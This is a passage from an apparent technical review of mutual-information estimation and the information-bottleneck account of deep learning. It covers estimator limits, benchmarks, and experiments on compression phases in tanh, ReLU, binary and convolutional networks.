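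The number of samples needed, N, depends on the number of possible states, k, and on how accurate the estimate must be. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, use a strict standard from Wu and Yang (2014), *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation*, which requires N to be at least of the order of k²/log² k. In the worst case, the plug-in estimator has a bias of order k/N and a random error of order log k/√N. Above the threshold, the bias is no larger than the random error, and the plug-in estimator does about as well as any estimator could. By this standard, the 10,000 test images of MNIST are enough for about ten binary units, and the 800 or so validation examples that later studies set aside from the 2017 task are enough for about seven. In a simulation with 1,000 samples of independent binary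 units, the estimates began to fall short of the true value at seven or eight units and then flattened out near 10 bits.

An estimate that fails this standard may still be roughly right if N is much larger than k. For a layer of 12 binary units, the strict standard would require over 100,000 samples, but the table shows that 10,000 samples leave an error of only about 0.3 bits out of 12. This is accurate enough to detect a compression phase of several bits, so some measurements outside Nothnagel and Geiger's limits are still useful.

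For slightly larger layers, though, every standard requires an impractical number of samples. Nothnagel and Geiger consider a layer of eight units with 8-bit activations, as in one earlier study, which has 2⁶⁴ (about 10¹⁹) possible patterns. Their standard requires about 10³⁵ samples, and the weaker one requires many more than 10¹⁹. Wu and Yang prove that even the best possible estimator needs on the order of k/log k samples, where k is the number of possible patterns. For this layer, that is over 10¹⁷.

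All these requirements are for the worst case. A trained layer may use only a few of its possible patterns, in which case far fewer samples would be enough. Nothnagel and Geiger reply that nobody knows in advance whether a layer does this, and that estimates close to log N early in training are a sign of saturation. Their own tests, on 375 binary networks, therefore focus on layers of ten units or fewer.

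### Binning a language model

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*, object to binning because of the memory it takes. They consider OLMo2 32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, 64 layers and 5,120 activations per token in each layer. With 50 bins, the usual method creates one entry for every bin of every activation. For a sequence of 512 tokens, that makes

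512 × 5,120 × 64 × 50 ≈ 8.4 billion entries.

At two bytes per entry, one sequence takes about 17 gigabytes, and Conklin and colleagues use 10,000 text samples for their estimates. Grouping the activation vectors into clusters takes much less memory, but it would require running a clustering algorithm 9,600 times, once for each of 64 layers at each of 150 saved stages of training. They instead use a soft-entropy estimator, which compares each vector with a fixed set of random directions.

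The number of possible activation patterns is a deeper problem for binning than memory. A program could reduce the 8.4 billion entries to 168 million small integers by storing only each activation's bin number. But a single layer would still have 50⁵¹²⁰ possible patterns, a number with about 8,700 digits. Almost every token in a new context would produce its own pattern, so the estimate would be close to log₂ N whatever the network had learned.

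### Neural estimators

Neural estimators train an additional network, called a critic, instead of counting patterns. The critic assigns a score f(x,t) to each pair of an input x and a representation t. A pair is matched if t is the representation of x, and mismatched if t comes from another input. The more T depends on X, the better a critic can separate the two kinds of pair.

Belghazi and colleagues introduced one such method, MINE (mutual information neural estimation), in 2018. It trains the critic to maximise

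(average of f over matched pairs) − ln(average of eᶠ over mismatched pairs).

If the averages are exact, this estimate is never greater than I(X;T), and the best possible critic makes the two equal. With a finite sample, the estimate can be unreliable because the exponential can let a few rare pairs dominate the second average.

Suppose the critic gives a score of 100 to every matched pair in the sample and 0 to every mismatched pair. MINE's estimate is then 100 nats. But if one in 10,000 mismatched pairs in the full distribution would also score 100, the true average of eᶠ is about e¹⁰⁰/10,000, and the formula should give ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats. A sample of 10,000 mismatched pairs has a 37% chance of including none of these high-scoring pairs, so it can't reliably reveal the error. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, use this argument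 to explain why a large value from MINE is unreliable. They also found an error in Belghazi and colleagues' proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples.

InfoNCE, another widely used method, works with batches of K matched pairs. For each pair, it divides eᶠ for the correct match by the average of eᶠ over all K candidates in the batch, then averages the logarithms of these ratios. The correct match is one of the K candidates, so the ratio is at most K and the estimate is at most log K. With a batch of 128 pairs, the estimate can't exceed 7 bits, and measuring 100 bits would take a batch of about 10³⁰ pairs.

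InfoNCE can work well when the mutual information is below the ceiling. Dong, Oktay and colleagues (*On Predictive Information in RNNs*, 2019) applied it to small recurrent networks and found it more accurate and less variable than two alternatives. When they trained the critic for too long on a fixed data set, it memorised the pairs and the estimates became too high. They therefore used separate validation data to decide when to stop training and a third data set for the final estimate. The estimates then matched the correct values in a problem simple enough to solve exactly.

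### A limit on guaranteed lower bounds

McAllester and Stratos proved that no method that guarantees a lower bound with high probability can avoid these ceilings. Suppose a procedure takes N samples and returns a number B that, whatever the distribution, is no greater than the true mutual information with at least 99% probability. Then for any distribution and any N of at least 50, B is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with at least 96% probability.

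| Samples | Ceiling of the plug-in estimator (bits) | Limit on a guaranteed lower bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 27 |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 34 |
| 1 million | 19.9 | 47 |
| 1 trillion | 39.9 | 87 |

The proof uses the fact that a sample reveals large numbers of possible values only through repetitions. If 10,000 samples are all different, they might come from a source with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ equally likely values, or from one with only 10 billion, because 10,000 draws from 10 billion values have only about a 0.5% chance of containing a repetition. A procedure that must almost never overestimate has to allow for the smaller source, whose entropy is 33 bits, so it cannot report much more than 33 bits for either. McAllester and Stratos construct a similar low-entropy substitute for any distribution. A lower bound on mutual information is also a lower bound on entropy, so the same limit applies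 to estimates of mutual information that must not be too high.

One can get around the theorem by making assumptions about the distribution or by giving up the guarantee. McAllester and Stratos gave up the guarantee, using an estimator based on the identity I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). It fits one probability model to X alone and another to X given Y, then subtracts the second model's average prediction loss from the first's. Each loss is an upper bound on an entropy, and one can measure it accurately from a moderate sample even when it is large. But the difference between two upper bounds may be higher or lower than the true mutual information.

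They tested it on pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian variables, with 3,000 training steps and 128 fresh samples at each step. In nats, the estimates were:

| True value | InfoNCE | MINE | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.73 | 2.57 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 4.82 | 9.38 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 4.85 | 34.56 | 104.18 |

InfoNCE stopped at its ceiling of ln 128 = 4.85 nats. The difference of entropies was just as accurate when its models assumed a logistic distribution instead of a Gaussian one. The test was easy, though, because the variables had a simple form and McAllester and Stratos tuned every method to get as close as possible to the known answer. The difference of entropies also doesn't solve the problem of deterministic networks with continuous activations, where I(X;T) is usually infinite and better models of T given X would keep raising the estimate without limit.

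Mutual information in language models easily exceeds the guaranteed limits. With this estimator, McAllester and Stratos found that two related news articles share about 120 bits. If that is roughly right, a hidden state that preserves a whole article has at least 120 bits of information about it, and a trillion samples would not be enough to establish this without further assumptions. I(T;Y) is much easier to estimate in classification, because it cannot exceed the entropy of the label, which is 3.3 bits for ten equally common classes.

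### A benchmark of current estimators

Foresti, Franzese and colleagues compared seven estimators on problems with known answers in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026). Some problems used pairs of variables drawn from distributions with known mutual information. In some of these, each variable was also passed through an invertible map, which makes the distribution more complicated but leaves the mutual information unchanged. Other problems used pairs of real images. In one test, the two images belonged to the same class but were otherwise chosen independently, so with ten classes their mutual information is 2.3 nats. In another, the images were related only through their brightness.

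No estimator was best in every setting. In low dimensions, methods based on the distances between neighbouring samples were the most accurate and needed the least computation. MINDE, which is based on diffusion models, was the best at estimating large mutual information in high dimensions. With 64-dimensional Gaussian variables, one version of it recovered about 100 of 128 nats. But when Foresti and colleagues converted each coordinate from a Gaussian to a uniform distribution, the same version recovered only 50 of the 128.

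The conversion is invertible, so it loses no information. Training also changes the distribution of a layer's activations, for example by pushing tanh units towards their limits. So even a state-of-the-art estimator might show a compression phase in a layer that keeps all its information. Much of an information-plane curve could reflect how hard the distribution is to model at each point in training.

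On images, the results depended on whether Foresti and colleagues first converted the images into shorter lists of numbers, called embeddings, with a separately trained network. The errors, in nats, were:

| Data | True value | MINE | MINE with the NWJ formula | MINDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST images, paired by class | 2.3 | 0.40 | 1.36 | 0.51 |
| MNIST images, paired by brightness | 5 | 2.30 | 3.49 | 0.93 |
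| CIFAR-10 embeddings, 16 numbers | 2.3 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10 embeddings, 512 numbers | 2.3 | 0.02 | 0.03 | failed |

InfoNCE was too slow on the raw MNIST images but had errors of only 0.01 and 0.03 nats on the embeddings. MINE and its relatives failed completely on raw CIFAR-10 images. The number of dimensions cannot fully explain these difficulties, because 784-pixel MNIST images caused far more trouble than 512-dimensional embeddings.

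Rounding errors also limit how much mutual information one can measure. Two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.999999 have 6.56 nats of mutual information. Their correlation is one millionth below 1, and Foresti and colleagues point out that this is roughly the precision of 32-bit arithmetic. A computer working at that precision can barely distinguish the correlation from 1, where the mutual information is infinite.

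### Failure on less than one bit

In *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?* (November 2026), Rahimimovassagh, Karwowski and Yousefi showed that even small amounts of information are not safe to measure, although the ceilings might suggest they are. The paper follows up their earlier study of ESM-2, a protein language model (a transformer trained on amino acid sequences). In that study, they asked whether the later layers lose information about how three or four mutations interact, compared with information about single mutations and pairs, which is close to asking what a network compresses.

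The first run suggested such a loss, with a contrast of −0.107 between the two kinds of information. A repeat with the same code, data and random seeds gave −0.017, and the sign depended on how they formed the mismatched pairs. In one case, a critic's estimate was −0.064 nats in the first run and 0.623 in the repeat. Running the same code on two machines with different processors reproduced both values exactly. Much of the contrast's instability came from dividing each final score by the highest score in any layer, and comparing the scores directly was far more stable.

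To find out whether stable estimates are also accurate, Rahimimovassagh and colleagues created an artificial representation with a known answer:

T = gEu + noise.

Here E is a single random number, u is a fixed direction, g is the strength of the signal, and the noise is equally strong in every direction. They gave T either 5,120 or 4,096 dimensions, to match two other protein language models, and used 7,352 training examples. At g = 1.5, the true mutual information between E and T is 0.59 nats, or 0.85 bits. The mean estimates over three repetitions, in nats, were:

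| Dimensions | True value | MINE | MINE with all scores limited | SMILE | Critic given the direction u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,120 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| 4,096 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.58 |

SMILE is a version of MINE that limits extreme scores for mismatched pairs. All three ordinary critics recovered 20% to 29% of the information, and 10% to 14% with a weaker signal (g = 1). Even these low estimates were stable across random seeds and correctly ranked the stronger signal above the weaker one, so stability and correct ranking are not evidence that an estimate is accurate.

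The log N ceiling cannot explain this failure, since it is 8.9 nats for N = 7,352. The critics had to find one informative direction among thousands of noisy ones. A critic that received only the component of T along u recovered 93% of the information at 5,120 dimensions and 99% at 4,096. However, this critic was given the direction and also had only one number to process, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two advantages. The experiment also did not use the protein models' real representations, in which information may be easier to find.

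There is some evidence that it is. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues also applied ridge regression, a simple linear method, to the real representations of both models. On held-out examples, it explained over 98% of the variance in the effects of single mutations and about 85% of the variance in the interactions of four mutations.

### Compressing before measuring

The main reply to these results is that a wide layer might not use all its dimensions. If the activations depend on only a few underlying variables, researchers can reduce them to a few numbers and measure the mutual information of those. The reduction cannot add information, by the data-processing inequality, and it loses none if it is one-to-one on the data.

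Gulati, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026) show that this can work well in *Mutual Information and Task-Relevant Latent Dimensionality*. They started with two sets of four Gaussian variables that shared 2 bits, and used fixed nonlinear networks to turn each set into 500 numbers. Their estimator reduces each set of 500 numbers to a few dimensions, then compares the results using a small critic. The reduction and the critic are trained together with InfoNCE. About 1,000 samples were enough to recover the correct number of underlying variables, and in an example with 1,024 samples the information estimate was also close to 2 bits. The method failed with too few samples or when each underlying variable contributed too little information.

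This counts against the claim that high dimensions alone make measurement impossible. It also suggests why the protein audit was so much harder. Gulati and colleagues' 500 numbers all depended on the same four variables, whereas in the audit only one direction contained the signal and all the others contained noise.

But a few dimensions can hold many bits. A single tanh unit has infinite information about a continuous input. If four underlying variables shared 100 bits instead of 2, InfoNCE would need a batch of 10³⁰ however well the reduction worked. Compressing first is promising for I(T;Y) in a classifier, which is only a few bits. It helps with I(X;T) only if noise or coarse rounding has already brought the true value down to a similar size.

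It is also hard to choose which parts of T to keep when estimating I(X;T), because nobody knows in advance which are safe to drop. This problem didn't arise in the CIFAR-10 benchmark, where the paired images shared only their class, so embeddings that preserved the class preserved all the mutual information between the images. I(X;T) concerns the whole input. Studies often keep the directions in which the activations vary most. If training shrinks the activations along one of these directions until their variance falls below the cut-off, the estimate can drop even though shrinking removes no information. This is geometric compression again, and studies of image networks that reduce the dimension of the activations first, or use matrix-based entropy instead, have to rule it out.

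One practical check, used by Rahimimovassagh and colleagues, is to create a representation of the same width with a known amount of information, apply the whole procedure to it with the same number of samples, and see how much of that information the procedure recovers. A bad result would be reason enough not to use the procedure. A procedure that passes could still fail on the real network, because the network's activations have a different distribution.

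## Tests on networks small enough to measure reliably

The 2017 network has only 4,096 possible inputs, so it avoids most of these measurement problems. Researchers can compute the binned quantities without sampling error, then retrain the network with one part of the setup changed. If a claim fails under such small changes, it is not a general result that could extend to larger models.

### Tanh, ReLU and linear units

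In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe and colleagues replaced tanh with ReLU in the hidden layers and kept the rest of the original experiment. ReLU has no upper limit, so they trained the network first, found the largest activation it had produced, and divided the range up to that value into 100 equal bins. I(X;T) rose in every ReLU layer and never fell.

The same contrast between tanh and ReLU appeared on MNIST, in a network with hidden layers of 1,024, 20, 20 and 20 units. The estimator assumed Gaussian noise on the activations. The tanh layers compressed, while the ReLU network compressed only in its output layer, which had sigmoid units. This comparison rests on a single training run, but other activation functions fit the pattern. On the 2017 task, softsign, which levels off at both ends more gently than tanh, produced modest compression, and softplus, a smoothed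 ReLU, produced none.

The growth of the weights explains the difference. As the weight of a tanh unit grows, the activations crowd into the outermost bins, which eventually lowers the binned information and looks like compression. A ReLU unit sends half of its inputs to zero, where they share a bin, but as its weight grows, the other half spread over more and more bins. With bins of fixed width, each doubling of the weight adds about half a bit of binned information.

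Whether compression appears depends as much on the bins as on the activation function. Saxe and colleagues also measured the tanh network with bins spaced evenly in the weighted sum before tanh, which makes them narrower near tanh outputs of −1 and 1. Most layers then showed no compression, although the network and its training were the same. With bins as fine as the computer's number format, I(X;T) fell only in the smallest layers near the very end of training, when some activations came so close to −1 or 1 that the computer stored them as the same number.

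Layers might also compress without saturating, if their units become copies of one another or ignore some directions of the input. To look for this, Saxe and colleagues studied linear networks, whose units output their weighted sums unchanged. With Gaussian inputs and assumed Gaussian noise of variance σ² on the hidden layer, a formula gives I(X;T) exactly, so no estimator is needed. For one unit with weight w and an input of variance 1, I(X;T) is ½ log₂(1 + w²/σ²), which rises with the size of w. For a full layer, I(X;T) depends on all the weights together, so it could in principle fall. Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks with 100 inputs and 100 hidden units to imitate a second linear network whose outputs contained noise, and saw no compression.

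### Training without gradient noise

To test whether gradient noise causes compression, Saxe and colleagues trained tanh and ReLU networks with both stochastic gradient descent and full-batch gradient descent, which lacks this noise. The tanh networks compressed about equally under both methods, and the ReLU networks did not compress under either. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had taken an abrupt drop in the ratio of the average gradient to its variation as the start of the diffusion phase. Saxe and colleagues found this drop in every network, including ReLU and linear networks that never compressed.

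Shwartz-Ziv reports, as evidence on the other side, that the point in training at which the gradient ratio drops is linearly related to the point at which compression begins, across different batch sizes. But both could depend on when the network has fitted most of its training data, because the average gradient is small from then on and the tanh units may start to saturate at about the same time. The correlation is weaker evidence than an experiment that removed the noise and still found compression.

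### The dispute over estimation

Tishby and Shwartz-Ziv replied on the public forum OpenReview while the paper was still under review. They wrote, "The authors don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly", and gave an example of a ReLU network with both phases. Saxe and colleagues then added two more estimators, one based on the Gaussian noise described above and one on distances between neighbouring samples, and still found no compression in ReLU layers. Noshad and colleagues later tested a ReLU network with their own estimator and saw two phases.

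The technical part of the reply, which Shwartz-Ziv sets out at more length, is about how Saxe and colleagues measured information. They used one range of bins for all layers and epochs, and one fixed noise level. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell, 2019) showed why this is a problem for ReLU. The largest activations differed by as much as a factor of 100 between layers and epochs, so sometimes nearly all of a layer's activations fell into the lowest bin.

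They therefore chose new bins for every layer at every epoch, placing the boundaries so that each bin held the same number of distinct activation values. In a second method, they scaled the assumed noise to the layer's largest activation. With either method, some ReLU networks compressed. Among 50 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, some compressed first and fitted afterwards, some only fitted, and some showed almost no change in I(X;T) in the hidden layers. The curves averaged over all 50 were nearly flat. Tanh still compressed most, but ELU and Swish, activation functions with no upper limit, also compressed on average.

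This disproves the strong version of the criticism, that compression requires saturation at both ends. But it doesn't restore the original claim, because whether a ReLU network compressed depended on its starting weights. Geiger points out that the adaptive bins are also hard to interpret, because they become narrower wherever activations accumulate. In a layer with one unit whose activations are all different, the bins always hold equal numbers of activations, so the estimate can't change. If the estimate falls in a wider layer, the cause must be repeated values, such as the zeros of inactive ReLU units, or changes in how the units' activations relate to one another.

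Weight decay had a much more consistent effect than the choice of starting weights. When Chelombiev and colleagues added it to the ReLU networks, they saw strong compression late in training, even when they averaged over 50 runs, and stronger penalties brought I(X;T) closer to the same value in all layers. Their estimation method adapts to the size of the activations, so smaller weights alone cannot explain this. Elad and colleagues, in results reviewed by Geiger, also saw compression on MNIST only with weight decay, but they used fixed noise, so smaller weights alone could have lowered their estimate.

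### Networks with exact information

Building the rounding into the network avoids the dispute over how to measure information. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, repeated the 2017 experiment with networks that round every activation to one of 256 values before passing it on. The rounding is active throughout training, though the gradients are computed without it. When two inputs produce the same rounded pattern, later layers receive identical values for both, so a fall in I(X;T) is a real loss of information. Since the calculation also covers all 4,096 inputs, the values are exact.

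In averages over 50 runs, the output layer first fitted and then compressed, whichever activation function the hidden layers used. The last hidden layer of the tanh network also compressed after fitting, though a small earlier compression interrupted the fitting phase. The earlier hidden layers kept nearly all the information throughout. In the ReLU network no hidden layer compressed, and in the last of them I(X;T) even increased slightly after about 1,800 epochs. Lorenzen and colleagues conclude that the 2017 result was not an artefact of binning, but that Saxe and colleagues were right about ReLU.

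The number of levels still affects the outcome. With 16 levels instead of 256, more layers lost information, but the networks also fitted the task less well. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, the networks lost almost no information between layers. This is expected, because even three units with 256 levels each have 2²⁴ possible patterns, or 4,096 for every possible input.

Lorenzen and colleagues found the same limit on MNIST. A ReLU network that narrowed to two units compressed slightly after about 1,500 epochs but reached only about 90% accuracy. Networks with wider layers exceeded 95%, and their I(X;T) was at its maximum in every layer except the last. By Nothnagel and Geiger's standard, MNIST also has too few images for this measurement, a problem the 2017 task does not have.

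Another exact calculation gave yet another result. Geiger describes work in which Nguyen and Choi used the 2017 task to train networks whose units switch on or off at random, with probabilities that depend on the previous layer. I(X;T) and I(T;Y) both rose throughout training, with no compression phase even when the training objective included a penalty meant to reduce I(X;T).

### Late compression in 375 binary networks

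The largest set of reliable measurements comes from Nothnagel and Geiger. They trained networks whose fully connected hidden layers output only zeros and ones, and measured mainly layers of ten units or fewer. They used the 2017 task, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes) and CIFAR-10, with several architectures and either no weight decay or one of ten strengths of it. They trained each of the 125 resulting configurations three times for 3,000 epochs.

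They summarised each layer's history with a compression factor,

ρ = (I_max − I_end) / I_max,

where I_max is the highest value of I(X;T) at any epoch and I_end is its average over the last 50 epochs. A layer that peaks at 8 bits and ends at 5 has a compression factor of 37.5%. All four data sets and all groups of experiments showed some compression, and in a large majority of experiments the factor was at least 25%. Stronger weight decay tended to increase it, clearly on the 2017 task and CIFAR-10 and less clearly on the other two.

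So compression in the information-theoretic sense does happen, and often. However, ρ is positive whenever a layer ends below its peak, and the paths behind similar values of ρ were very different:

- On MNIST, a network with 96.8% accuracy compressed within the first hundred epochs and ended just above log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. Its last hidden layer had apparently collapsed to about one pattern per digit.
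- On Fashion-MNIST, I(X;T) in the last hidden layer of one network fell and then rose again until it nearly matched the layer before, which suggests that the last layer had become redundant.
- On CIFAR-10, a network with only 53.3% accuracy compressed early, before I(T;Y) had risen much.

In all three, I(X;T) was highest at the first epoch. Nothnagel and Geiger attribute this to the starting weights. Small random weights give a binary unit random outputs, so different inputs produce many different patterns. In a tanh network, the same weights give activations close to zero, which occupy only a few bins. The initial rise of I(X;T) in the 2017 experiment may therefore have come from binning, in which case the network's information about its input could only have fallen from its starting value.

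### Compression and accuracy

Saxe and colleagues found networks in all four combinations of compression and generalisation:

| | Generalised well | Overfitted |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed | tanh, standard training set | tanh, trained on 30% of the data |
| Did not compress | ReLU, and a linear network | linear network with as many training examples as inputs |

By these measures of I(X;T), then, a network can generalise without compressing, and compression doesn't prevent overfitting. Testing the weaker claim that compression tends to help requires comparing many networks. Chelombiev and colleagues compared accuracy with the amount of compression in their ReLU networks and found no significant correlation for the network as a whole, but they did find one for the output layer alone. The output-layer correlation is not surprising, because that layer represents the network's confidence in each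 class, and a confident network produces fewer distinct output patterns.

Nothnagel and Geiger computed rank correlations between I(X;T) and validation accuracy at the end of training, separately for each architecture and layer. If compression helps, the correlation should be negative. Some of the statistically significant results were:

| Data | Hidden layers | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 task | 10-8-6-4, each layer measured | +0.50 to +0.60 |
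| MNIST | 1024-20-20-20-10 | −0.76 |
| MNIST | 50-10-10 | +0.38 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1024-20-20-20-10 | −0.36 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 50-10-10 | +0.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet-5, an early convolutional design | −0.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet-5 with narrower layers | +0.49 |

Except on the 2017 task, these values are all for a last hidden layer of ten units, but their sign changes with the layers before it. Of the 19 reported correlations, 12 are significantly positive, 4 are significantly negative and 3 are not significant. Two of the positive correlations come from layers used on the 2017 task that were too wide for reliable estimates. Four others come from networks in which one layer varied between two and ten units. A binary layer of two units can pass on at most 2 bits, too few to identify ten classes, so low information and low accuracy have to occur together in networks with such a layer. Excluding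 these six correlations leaves six positive and four negative.

Weight decay had no uniform effect either. In the first MNIST network in the table, stronger weight decay went with higher I(X;T) and lower accuracy. In the small Fashion-MNIST network, both quantities rose at first and then fell. Nothnagel and Geiger suggest that a layer can have a low I(X;T) either because it has dropped irrelevant details or because it has failed to learn the task. Subtracting I(T;Y) would help separate these cases, but the correlations use the total I(X;T).

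Ignoring irrelevant inputs may still be useful. Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network with 30 inputs that determined the target and 70 that were irrelevant to it. Information about the irrelevant inputs rose and then fell, as the intuition behind the bottleneck account suggests. But it fell while the network was still fitting the training data, and total I(X;T) showed no compression because information about the relevant inputs was growing. A network may therefore discard irrelevant information without this showing in the information plane.

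Some researchers still defend the two-phase account. In *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics*, de Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025) trained a small two-layer transformer on division modulo 96 and on combining permutations of five objects. Both tasks show grokking, and in each the estimated I(X;T) began to fall at about the step when the network began to generalise, roughly 5,000 steps for division and 100,000 for permutations. This match in timing across two such different tasks is suggestive, but de Mello Koch and Ghosh did not prevent or strengthen compression to test whether generalisation would change as a result. Their network also has hundreds of units per layer, far too many for estimates of I(X;T) to be reliable.

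### Geiger's tally

Geiger reviewed 20 sets of experiments on information planes, most of them on small networks and simple image data. Lorenzen and colleagues count six with compression, five without and nine with mixed results. One of the five without compression is by Shwartz-Ziv himself, with Alemi, on infinite collections of infinitely wide networks. Researchers argued against a causal link between compression and generalisation in six of the 20, and for one in only a few.

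Geiger's main point is that information planes made with different estimators show different quantities under the same axis labels, so two studies that seem to disagree may both be right. Most of the reported falls are compatible with geometric compression. Geiger also finds the evidence against a causal link more convincing than the evidence for it, whichever kind of compression is meant.

### Which claims survive

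The fitting phase appears in almost all of these tests. Compression often occurs in output layers, and in hidden layers under conditions that include saturating units, binary activations and weight decay. It need not come after fitting, and it does not require gradient noise. Compression is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation.

The claim that each layer settles at its own point on the bottleneck frontier has been tested much less. Shwartz-Ziv repeats it, again based on rounded activations. In the exact experiment with 256 levels, most hidden layers stay near the corner of the plane where T keeps everything about X. A plain copy of the input would also be there, so reaching the frontier at that point is trivial.

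In response to the success of invertible networks, Shwartz-Ziv suggests that such networks gradually separate the relevant parts of the input from the irrelevant ones before the final classification step. Saxe and colleagues' result with 70 irrelevant inputs and the collapse to ten patterns on MNIST both fit a broader version of this idea, in which learning reorganises information and only sometimes removes it. Total I(X;T) cannot measure this reorganisation, so testing the idea in larger networks requires either tracking a specific part of the input or measuring the geometry of the representation.

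## Measurements on convolutional image networks

Convolutional networks were the first larger networks studied after the small ones in the early experiments. A convolutional layer slides small filters over an image and records how strongly each filter responds at every position. Each filter's grid of responses is called a channel. In VGG16, an image classifier with 16 layers of weights, the first layer turns a 32-by-32-pixel photograph from CIFAR-10 into 64 channels, or 65,536 activations. Without strong assumptions, no estimator can measure I(X;T) reliably in a layer this wide, so researchers measured quantities that are easier to compute instead. These substitutes depend on different properties of the network, and one of them can fall without I(X;T) falling.

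### Entropy from similarities between images

Matrix-based entropy, which later studies also apply to language models, avoids estimating probabilities. One runs a batch of N images through the network and calculates how similar each pair of activation vectors is:

K_ij = exp(−‖t_i − t_j‖² / σ²).

The similarity is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. The kernel width σ determines how far apart two vectors must be to count as different. Dividing K by N gives a matrix A whose eigenvalues λ are never negative and add up to 1, as probabilities do. One can therefore put them into the usual entropy formula:

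S(A) = −Σ λᵢ log₂ λᵢ.

This entropy is the limit, as α approaches 1, of the matrix-based Rényi entropies S_α(A) = log₂(Σ λᵢ^α) / (1 − α). It is log₂ N bits if all N vectors are far apart and zero if they are identical. Ten tight, well-separated clusters of equal size give log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

The joint entropy S(X,T) comes from multiplying the similarity matrices of X and T entry by entry and rescaling the result. Two images count as similar in this product only if both their pixels and their activations are similar. The substitute for I(X;T) is S(X) + S(T) − S(X,T).

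Matrix-based entropy responds to geometric compression, so it can fall even when T loses no information about the image. If a batch contains two images whose activations have a similarity of 0.5, the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25 and the entropy is 0.81 bits. If training moves the activations closer together, to a similarity of 0.9, the entropy falls to 0.29 bits. The activations are still different, though, so T identifies the image just as well as before.

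An earlier version of the method calculated a separate similarity matrix for each channel and multiplied them together. With 512 channels, a similarity of 0.9 in every channel becomes 0.9⁵¹², or about 4 × 10⁻²⁴, so all images look unrelated. In *Convergence Behavior of DNNs with Mutual-Information-Based Regularization*, Jónsson, Cherubini and Eleftheriou (2020) found that this version violated the data-processing inequality on VGG16. In *Information Plane Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Matrix-Based Rényi's Entropy*, Wickstrøm, Løkse and colleagues (2019) instead calculated one similarity from all the channels of a layer. Their estimates satisfied the inequality in all but one layer of VGG16.

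For each layer, they chose the σ that brought the similarity matrix closest to an ideal one, where images of the same class have similarity 1 and all other pairs have similarity 0. The range of widths they tried grows and shrinks with the average distance between activations, so uniform shrinking should not lower the estimate, which is an advantage over fixed bins. Clustering by class does lower the estimate, and choosing σ this way makes the measure especially sensitive to it.

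The method's sampling error has an upper bound that does not depend on the number of dimensions. However, the bound applies to the matrix-based quantity, not Shannon information, and only for orders α above 1, whereas Wickstrøm and colleagues used the limit as α approaches 1. They also used batches of 100 images, which capped every estimate at log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. In a later test on 100-dimensional Gaussian variables, the estimates correlated at about 0.99 with the true values but did not match them. The curves can therefore show trends at best, not amounts in bits.

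### Training images and test images

Wickstrøm and colleagues trained VGG16 on CIFAR-10 until it classified nearly all the training images and about 90% of the test images correctly. Several layers showed a fitting phase followed by a compression phase on the training images. The fitting phase was still clear on the test images, but only the output layer compressed.

Both measurements used the same weights, and a network that has learned to discard irrelevant detail should also discard it from new images. The difference probably arises because training pulls the training images of each class closer together than new images of that class. This would lower the matrix-based estimate on the training set even if the network had become no better at discarding irrelevant detail.

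They also asked whether compression begins before practitioners would normally stop training. Early stopping ends training when held-out accuracy has not improved for a set number of iterations, called the patience. They tested this on a much smaller, fully connected ReLU network trained on MNIST. With a patience of five iterations, training would have ended before several layers started to compress, but a longer patience would have let it continue into the compression phase.

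In 2019 they took this as a sign that compression may be linked to overfitting. The published version, *Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Tensor Kernels and Matrix-Based Entropy* (2023), adds that stopping early is not always best, because in some large networks the test error rises and then falls again if training continues, a pattern called double descent. The link to overfitting is therefore only a suggestion, and it comes from the small network, not VGG16.

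The MNIST network had the same layer widths as the one in which Saxe and colleagues saw no compression in the ReLU hidden layers. Wickstrøm and colleagues added batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations within a batch, but they also used a different measure, and that alone may explain the opposite result.

*Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025) reports two phases in VGG16 and in ResNet10, a small residual network, over 1,000 epochs on CIFAR-10. The entropy of each layer, plotted on the horizontal axis, rose and then fell while the information about the label kept increasing. The exact entropy of a wide layer would almost never change for a fixed set of different images, so this fall probably also reflects activations moving closer together.

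### More than two phases

Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2023), in *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*, still measured Shannon mutual information, but first reduced both variables to a few numbers. Their network had three convolutional layers, with 8, 16 and 32 filters, and two fully connected layers. They trained it on MNIST and multiplied the activations by random factors close to 1, which keeps I(X;T) finite.

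Butakov and colleagues reduced each image to four numbers with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input from a narrow middle layer. They also reduced each layer's activations to four numbers, using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance. They then estimated the mutual information between the two sets of numbers from the distances between neighbouring samples.

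The measurements showed no clear large-scale compression phase. Instead, there seemed to be several shorter phases of fitting and compression, and their number varied from layer to layer. The first change from fitting to compression came when the loss began to fall faster, whereas in the 2017 account compression starts after the network has fitted most of its training data.

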